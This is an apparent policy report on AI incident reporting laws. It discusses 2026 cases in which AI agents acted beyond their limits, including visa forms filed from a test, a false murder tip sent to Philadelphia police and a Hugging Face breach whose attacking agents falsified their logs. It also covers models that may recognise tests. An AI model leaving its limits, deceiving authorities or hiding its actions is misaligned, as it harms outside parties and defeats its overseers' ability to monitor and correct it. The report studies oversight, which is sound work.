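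For Philadelphia, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates as 18 July, 28 September and 7 October. The visa figures are ranges because the sources give only months for the submissions. They are based on the report in TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, and on a White House statement, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, that Anthropic found these cases in late September. One outlet dates the August forms to 2025, which would make the delay more than a year, but other accounts put all 20 forms in 2026. The number of forms comes from unnamed State Department officials, and Anthropic's own report does not identify the agency.

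In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 81 days of delay passed before Anthropic discovered the incident. A reporting deadline doesn't shorten that period, because the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. If the false tip had been reportable, the nine days Anthropic took after discovery would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit. The 72 days before discovery would probably not have violated either. Both limits apply to reports to the state, so neither would have entitled the police department that received the tip to be told. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

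Anthropic found most of its cases by reading old transcripts. According to its report, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), it began the review in July with cybersecurity tests. It then extended the search to any test in which Claude might have reached the internet, looking first for serious incidents and later for minor ones.

This search showed that the company's monitoring had missed the events when they happened, which counts against it. But the company kept looking for less serious cases after finding no further grave ones, and then disclosed what it found, which counts in its favor. The EPA capped penalties in the 1990s to encourage chemical firms to search their own files in the same way.

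The affected organisations could not easily have found these cases themselves. Twenty incomplete visa forms and one message in a spam folder look like the junk that any public website receives. Hugging Face noticed its attacker because the attack was large, but could not tell the public whose agents were responsible. Small incidents may therefore stay hidden unless the developer looks for them, and the developer may still be needed to identify the source of large ones.

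There is no reliable count of these incidents. The TechRadar column estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The column's own tally puts the true number at more than 80. Calculating a rate from either figure would require knowing how many tests the companies ran. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, KQED warned that the other companies' silence did not mean they had none. Google and Meta have since disclosed failures of their own.

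GovAI says these incidents came to light through outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that suffered breaches and the developers' own announcements. None became public through a mandatory report. California keeps developers' reports confidential, so it may have received some that the public doesn't know about. Its first anonymized summary is not due until 2027.

### Proposals to widen the duty to report

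GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
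7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face breach illustrates most of these recommendations. Better tracing might have removed the five days when the attacker was unknown. An independent investigator would not have had to accept an 18-day window, and a duty to preserve data would have given that investigator data from May to examine. The second recommendation matters because all the main cases of 2026 happened in testing or training, before or apart from any sale to a customer.

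Including near misses is the most demanding item on the list. Agents constantly run into restrictions, and a law that required a report each time would overwhelm the office that received them. NHTSA dropped many minor crashes from its order for a similar reason. The recommendation would need a defined severity threshold.

Arnold and Llerena suggest deciding what must be reported by how much officials would learn from it. A developer would report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or show a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if it harmed no one. These criteria sensibly describe what regulators want to know, but "unexpected" is a matter of opinion, and the company would be the first to judge. Partly for that reason, Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have the power to refine the rules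 as it learns which events matter, and to investigate when a report gives too little detail.

They put less weight on speed than GovAI, which wants early reports. They think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could go into periodic reports, with only a brief initial notice where fast reporting would interfere with containing the problem. American nuclear plants already do roughly this, with a telephone call within hours and a written report within 60 days. However, victims should be told promptly even when the report to the regulator comes later. On the day it found the tip, Anthropic could have given Philadelphia's police the one fact they needed.

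Arnold and Llerena also want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting bad results by skipping the assessments or doing them badly. SB 53 only partly solves that problem.

A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. It would cover hazards that SB 53 leaves out, whether or not anyone had been harmed. Senators are also considering a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that a company was taking reasonable precautions. Neither proposal was law when Merken and Scarcella wrote in September.

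Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have publicly called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach. They may have learned from the experience, and they may also have noticed that OpenAI has already disclosed so much that it would lose little from a rule requiring its competitors to do the same. S.C. Johnson Wax gained in a similar way when it gave up chlorofluorocarbons before its rivals.

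In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, described SB 53 as a first step and urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report lists decisions the state still has to make, such as which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort the reports they receive. One contributor now works at the office that receives California's reports, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

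### The White House demands disclosure

On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Five days later it learned about the visa forms and the false murder tip. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the task force responded by demanding that companies across the industry immediately disclose incidents involving their models, help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat. The task force's leaders said this was "not optional".

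Their statement named no penalties for a company that refused and no means of enforcement. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) repeats. The word "mandate" in the headlines was therefore premature. A company might still obey, since few would want to offend an administration that buys their products and can investigate them, but that political pressure could fade when attention moves elsewhere.

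The task force did assign one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, to design a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that on 17 October the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, cited the visa forms as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

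| Federal measure | Status in autumn 2026 | What it asks for | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force statement, 9 October | Government demand, not a law or regulation | Immediate disclosure and repair | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices, 16 October | Voluntary guidance | Notice to affected parties and the government | None |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary pledge | Internal controls, auditors and an oversight committee | None |
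| Michael's reporting system | Planned | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Not decided |
| Bill on dangerous behaviour | Proposed | Reports of acts such as evading oversight | None unless enacted |

### Defining a loss of control

The day after the task force met, the technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published definitions that such a system could use. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because Trump has told federal agencies to do so.

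In this document, a control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit limits their operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. It doesn't matter whether the action affected anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

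These terms classify events by loss of control, whereas SB 53 mostly classifies them by harm. If an agent left its test environment, browsed the internet for an hour and changed nothing, that would be a near miss in aviation because no damage resulted. Under the federal definition it would be a full incident, and a near miss would be an escape attempt that a safeguard only just stopped. Regulators would get their first report much earlier under a law built on this definition than they do under California's.

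The Hugging Face breach clearly meets the definition. Hoefer thinks the visa forms also look much like a control incident, since the model was told to stay in a practice environment and left it. The murder tip is harder to classify. Anthropic, the operator, had sent Claude to perform tasks on real websites and so had allowed some contact with them. But "implicit" limits presumably rule out giving the police false information about a murder. It is also unclear whether one message in a spam folder is "significant", and the three agencies left the scoring of severity for later work.

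The definition leaves out cases in which an attacker takes over an agent by feeding it hidden instructions, because the agent is then following orders, though from the wrong person. This separates models that misbehave by themselves from models that an attacker is using to do harm. The TechRadar column objects that the victim suffers either way. That is a reasonable objection to using the definition alone, but a weaker one if Michael's system also collects jailbreaks, as the task force intends.

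Three of the ten practices, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, concern reporting. A developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including systems used only to reach the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. It should meet its legal duties to report, then voluntarily send information on control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain why the agent acted as it did, as well as which systems it entered. The developer should also publish any information it is required to, within any deadline that applies.

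If Anthropic and OpenAI had promptly followed the first of these practices, the police in Philadelphia and the government in Australia would have heard about the incidents sooner, though only after the companies had noticed them. The record of voluntary schemes for nanomaterials gives little reason to expect every developer to report near misses to the government.

On 2 November, NIST published a report on a May workshop that had more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice announcing the report, still lists sharing incident information among future tasks.

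### Candour and liability

A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that such a report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident. This old conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies accountable for them has become more pressing now that California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI.

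Lawyers have already begun to advise accordingly. The National Law Review article, co-written by a contributor to a NIST consortium on AI, suggests that companies run incident investigations under the direction of counsel where appropriate, so that they can claim legal privilege over the results. It also predicts that courts will come to use the voluntary practices as a standard for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. If so, ignoring the practices is a legal risk, but following them creates documents that a company's opponents in court would want to obtain. The natural compromise is to have a lawyer edit the report, which would probably leave less of what engineers need.

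Clayton has asked for dialogue that is "candid and comprehensive", but in the same interview he said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. Both positions are reasonable, but a developer deciding how much to write down will probably pay more attention to the second. GovAI's proposed trial of safe harbours is meant to make developers more willing to disclose problems, much as the FAA's protections do for pilots who report their own mistakes. The drafters would have to decide when the time limit for reporting starts. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it but 81 days after the model sent it, so whether the report seems prompt depends on the starting date. A limit that started when the company should have known about the incident would protect only companies that monitor their models properly.

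### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside auditors could make such judgements possible, because they might see an incident that the company had missed or chosen not to report. In the September accord, AI companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor their models, work with independent auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the monitoring. They have since agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The committee, which will judge whether the companies are keeping their promises, should meet by 31 January 2027. The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days, counted from its first formal meeting, end on 12 February.

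## Which lessons carry over to AI models, and which do not

The case for AI reporting laws depends on AI being similar enough to earlier technologies for their history to be a guide. One important similarity is that a developer usually learns of a danger before anyone else and has reasons to keep quiet about it. But AI models also differ from boilers, drugs and aircraft. Some of these differences rule out reporting methods that worked for earlier technologies, while others only change who should report, or when.

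### Short lives and many uses

A drug stays the same molecule for decades, so a regulator can connect the cases if three patients suffer the same rare reaction over five years. An AI developer may replace a model before the third report arrives, and the new version may lack the fault or have a worse one. Old reports stay useful only if the regulator knows what the two versions have in common, so each report should identify the exact version and the safeguards used with it.

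Rapid change also makes the law harder to write. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding specific rules, such as a required test protocol, as knowledge grows. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of reportable harms and revising it regularly. The two recommendations are compatible, because a company can work towards a broad safety goal but can't meet a 15-day reporting deadline without knowing which harms it must report. To keep the set of reportable harms up to date, the agency needs the power to change it without waiting for the legislature.

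AI's many uses also make its harms hard to track. Wei and Heim compare AI with pesticides, which can harm the farm worker who sprays them and the family that eats the crop. American pesticide reports pass through poison centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies, because no single body sees all the harm. Reporting is simpler for chemical spills and railway accidents, because the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes a single report and sends it to the right agency. An AI office could do the same, passing a hospital's report to the health regulator and a bank's to the financial one. It would also have to compare the reports, since one fault in a model could have caused the harm in both.

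Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary scheme would transfer as easily. NASA's railway version attracted only 23 of about 800 American railway companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which barely exist in AI. Low participation would matter less among the few frontier developers than among the many firms that build products on their models.

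### Danger before release, and near misses without a score

The main AI incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing, so a reporting duty that began at release would have missed them. Drug trials are the best precedent, because companies must report serious unexpected reactions while a drug is still experimental. But people in a drug trial have agreed to take part and doctors monitor them, whereas Hugging Face never agreed to be part of OpenAI's test. It would be odd for a law to require less of an AI developer during testing than after release.

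It is also hard to tell how serious an AI near miss was. Nuclear analysts can score an event because they have a detailed model of each plant's defences. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and a password on the next computer stops it. To score this event the same way, an analyst would need to know how likely the agent was to get the password, how likely anyone was to notice, and what the agent would have done next. Nobody has reliable estimates of these, and they could change with the next model.

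Wei and Heim describe the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as immature. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that disclosures will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analyzing incidents. But NASA's analysts find hazards in pilots' reports without calculating the odds of a crash. AI regulators could likewise ask simpler questions, such as how many safeguards remained and whether anybody noticed the escape. Unlike a nuclear operator, a developer can also put the same agent back in a simulation of the same situation a thousand times and count how often it escapes.

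### Missing denominators and missing operators

A regulator can calculate an incident rate only if it knows how much people use each model. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which the major developers averaged only 15% for openness about their models' effects after release, including how people use them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count the requests, so the problem is more that companies don't publish usage figures than that they lack them.

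The incident rate also depends on which uses the regulator counts. Suppose agents built on a model break out of their limits 20 times in a year. If they performed 10 million tasks, the rate is 2 per million. If the company instead divides by all 2 billion requests to the model, most of them for things like correcting grammar, the rate falls to 0.01 per million and the agents look 200 times safer. A law could fix this fairly easily by requiring separate totals for each kind of use.

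Hazard reporting is harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang point out that the developers of these models can't observe what goes wrong. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that open-weight models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs to search.

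A developer that releases a model's weights can't see how people use it, just as drug makers can't see their patients and depend on reports from doctors. Matias and Zhang similarly want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the companies that host models could publish the number of downloads or queries. Those counts would help in calculating incident rates, but a host can't see how a model is used after it is downloaded. People who use a model to commit crimes won't report themselves, so victims would have to supply most of the incident reports. The developer's most valuable report would be about hazards it found before release, because it can't recall the weights afterwards.

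### Models that may recognise a test

Unlike a rat in a toxicology study, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, and behave better than it would in use. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, gives it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise the problem. In one real case, the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own logs.

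If a model explains how to do something dangerous during a test, it clearly has that ability, but if it fails to, it may lack the ability or be hiding it. A duty to report bad results therefore still works, while approving a model because of its good results becomes less reliable. Investigators also need records that the model can't alter.

### A dangerous capability with no victim

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its unreleased model helps amateurs make a dangerous toxin. It asks 40 volunteers with no scientific training to write a production plan, half using the model and half using only a search engine. Nobody makes the toxin, and the company locks the plans away once experts have judged them. The experts rate 9 of the 20 plans written with the model as workable, compared with 2 of the other 20. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 3%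 of the time, so the model probably helps, although the test was small.

| Reporting trigger | Does it cover this result? | What else would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No | Someone uses the model to hurt people |
| Near miss | No | Someone attempts harm, and a safeguard or luck prevents it |
| Knowledge of risk | Yes | Nothing, if the company accepts that the result shows a serious risk |

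Extending reporting to near misses, as GovAI recommends, would not cover this result. The model's ability is a hazard, but nothing in the test came close to hurting anyone, because the volunteers only wrote plans under supervision. The test was not a control near miss under NIST's definition either, since the model did what its operator asked. If a customer later requested the same help and a filter stopped him, that would be a near miss.

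A duty modelled on section 8(e) of the American chemicals law would apply once the company had the experts' scores. The company might argue that 40 people were too few, or that rival models already gave the same help. Chemical firms don't have to report a result that only confirms a well-established effect, but copying that exemption into an AI law would be a mistake. If each model were slightly more helpful than the last, every developer could claim that its result was already known, and nobody would report the point at which the help became serious.

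One solution is to define a reportable score in advance. The law could require a report whenever people using the model succeed at least twice as often as people without it. In this test the rates were 45% and 10%, so the company would have to report. However, a fixed score can become outdated and encourage developers to do only the minimum. Schuett and colleagues see these weaknesses in specific rules generally. A law could combine the fixed score with a broader duty to report other evidence of serious risk. Neither requirement would catch a company that never ran the test, so the law would also have to require testing.

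In spring 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company notified no regulator in advance, according to Persuasion's opinion article *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026). It decided on its own to withhold the model from the public and recruit partners such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase to fix the flaws. Withholding the model was probably better than releasing it, but the government depended on Anthropic's willingness to disclose what it had found. Once officials knew, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve urgently convened bank leaders, according to Dean Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*.

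### Reports that are dangerous to publish

A full report of the toxin test would contain 11 workable plans for making a toxin, nine of them written with the model's help, so publishing it could cause the harm that reporting is meant to prevent. Aviation reports seldom pose this risk, because a criminal gains little from learning that a taxiway marking is confusing. AI reports are more like reports of security flaws, which Wei and Heim say are risky to share. Bommasani and colleagues add that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, often works on other companies' models too, so one published report could expose several products.

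They would make general information about risks public, especially if other models have already shown the same risks, but give the details first to people who can fix the problem. The public could learn that the model raised amateurs' success rate from 10% to 45%, while only a few government specialists read the plans. Those specialists would need strong security, because a collection of such reports would be worth stealing.

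Secrecy also has costs, as the surgeon who searched the FDA's public database for stapler failures discovered. Software engineers have a method called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which keeps a flaw secret only for a time. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an internet router:

1. She reports it privately to the manufacturer, or to a coordinator if several manufacturers use the same code.
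2. They agree on a date for publication, say 90 days away, and the manufacturer writes a fix.
3. Customers install the fix.
4. She publishes the details, so that other engineers can learn from the flaw.

The date gives the manufacturer time to act but also a reason not to delay.

AI developers could adopt much of this if they let outsiders look for flaws. According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for independent testing. A coordinator would also have to warn every developer whose models might share a flaw, and sometimes the businesses that use those models.

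Fixing a reported hazard is the harder part. A manufacturer can correct a line of code, but a developer that trains a model to refuse one request may find that different wording still works. If the danger is the model's ability itself, the remedy may lie outside the model. Software companies could patch the flaws that Mythos found, so withholding the model gave them useful time. But nobody can patch the human body against a toxin, so the plans for one would be just as dangerous after 90 days, and the details might have to stay secret permanently.

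### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has put part of this process into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software and devices ranging from smartphones to industrial equipment. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale.

Manufacturers must report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that somebody has used without the system owner's permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page and Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) give these deadlines:

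| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once it is reasonably certain the event has happened, after a quick assessment if necessary. The manufacturer files one report through an online portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A national response team receives the report and alerts its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, though it can delay the alert for security reasons. The Act also changes how public authorities coordinate disclosure, according to the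 study *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024).

The company must also tell affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Under the legal text on EUR-Lex, ENISA adds a flaw to Europe's public database only after a fix or other protective measure is available. The same text provides that "the mere act of notification" does not increase a company's liability. This protection is modest, since customers can presumably still sue over the flaw itself.

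According to a European Parliament summary, anyone may report other vulnerabilities voluntarily. But the portal opened without a way to submit voluntary reports, including reports of near misses. ENISA plans to add one later.

The Act covers only some AI software. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, software that people can reach only through a browser is not itself a covered product, but an app can be covered together with the remote computing it needs. The same chatbot might therefore fall under the Act as a phone app but not in a browser. Free, open-source software that nobody makes money from is outside the Act, although some organisations that support such software will have limited reporting duties from December 2027.

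The reporting triggers leave larger gaps. A flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't have to be reported, however dangerous it is. The toxin test would not trigger a report, because it revealed something the model could do rather than an attack on it. Anthropic would not have had to report what Mythos could do either. The makers of the flawed software would have had to report only the flaws that attackers were already using.

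AI laws could still borrow the short first notice, the single portal and the duty to tell users. They could also borrow from the definition of a severe incident, which includes some events that are only "capable of" causing damage, such as an intruder getting into the system that sends out security updates. Similar wording in an AI law could cover the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had yet used them to hurt people.

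### Reports, approval and safety cases

Bommasani and colleagues argue for reporting as a first step because it is relatively cheap and would help governments write better rules later. Companies bear the cost of reporting only when something happens, and officials can learn of dangers nobody thought to list. Singer, Ziosi and others make a similar argument in their Carnegie report. They say that acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed, so California's law should produce evidence for later rules. Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so they are not independent.

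The most serious objection is that reports come too late if the harm is irreversible. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and compensation work only when someone can pay for the damage afterwards, which nobody could do after a catastrophe. It calls for licences, independent tests before release and legal power to stop a model. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, also wants lawmakers to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. She points out that America has regulated powerful technologies before, from railways to nuclear energy.

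This objection defeats a scheme triggered only by harm. It is weaker against a duty to report hazards, which could have alerted officials to the toxin result before release. But an official who received that report would also need the power to delay the release.

A safety case is one way to use that power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, an independent reviewer checks it, and a regulator or the company's board decides what to do. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. Engineers turned to this approach after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s suggested that following design rules didn't make companies think hard enough about safety.

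Buhl and colleagues' example has four parts:

- **Scope:** who can use the model and with what safeguards. It allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new case.
- **Objective:** a chance below 1 in 10 million a year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people.
- **Argument:** the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event.
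- **Evidence:** the developer's tests, reports from outside testers and expert advice.

The company in the toxin example could no longer rely on that argument, because 9 of the 20 volunteers who used the model had succeeded. It would instead have to show that its safeguards would stop a customer from getting the same help.

Experience could never prove that the objective had been met, because 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year would require about 30 million years without such an event. A safety case must therefore depend on tests and reasoning, including tests that the model may recognise as tests. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective, and that critics think safety cases can give false assurance. They also say that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate the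 safety of much more dangerous models. Incident reports would at least show when an assumption in a safety case was wrong.

Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan and now works at OpenAI, opposes FDA-style licensing of AI. He argues that general-purpose AI poses too many kinds of risk for one body to judge, and that a licensing agency would have too much power and face political pressure. He also thinks doing nothing is unlikely to work. His argument about the range of risks is a good one against reviewing every possible use, but weaker against reviewing a few catastrophic risks.

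A government may block a model even if it has no approval process. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compares the dispute to an imaginary America without an FDA, where officials boast of not licensing drugs and then ban one indefinitely after a few patients go to hospital. With a formal process, companies could at least know in advance what evidence they needed.

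### Lawsuits, staff and delay

Reporting may punish honest companies. Wei and Heim think AI companies may fear legal or competitive consequences if they report, and Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies an incentive not to. Bommasani and colleagues reply that common standards and outside checks could reduce a company's legal exposure by letting it show that it followed good practice. That would help a careful company more than one whose report revealed carelessness. Khan wants enforcers to use existing liability laws against AI companies and hold their executives accountable, which would make candid reports riskier. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the report but leave other evidence open to the courts, much as the FAA does with pilots.

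A requirement to publish can also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosure of uncontroversial facts than of subjective opinions. Requiring a company to publish the date and details of an incident would therefore be legally safer than requiring it to publish its opinion of how dangerous its model is.

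The agency also needs people to read the reports. Wei and Heim warn that if the reporting threshold is too low, reports of doubtful value may overwhelm the system. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reporting would cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be much larger. Hazard reports from a few frontier developers would probably cost far less to handle, because there would be far fewer of them. But the staff would need unusual expertise, which Schuett and colleagues urge governments to build up quickly. Starting with a narrow set of events would help, as long as the set included dangerous test results.

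Others worry that disclosure will become a substitute for regulation. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge criticism of "transparency washing", in which companies publish more but nothing else changes. Khan treats Meta as a warning because its attempts at self-governance seemed to her mainly intended to keep regulators away. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but can't deal with the wider problems of the technology industry. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing as well as transparency.

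This worry has some historical support. Britain's Board of Trade had the power to collect railway accident reports for almost fifty years before it gained the power to order better brakes. Bommasani and colleagues answer that governments should have a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. An AI reporting law could include such a plan by requiring the agency to propose new safety rules by a fixed date or explain publicly why the reports don't justify any.
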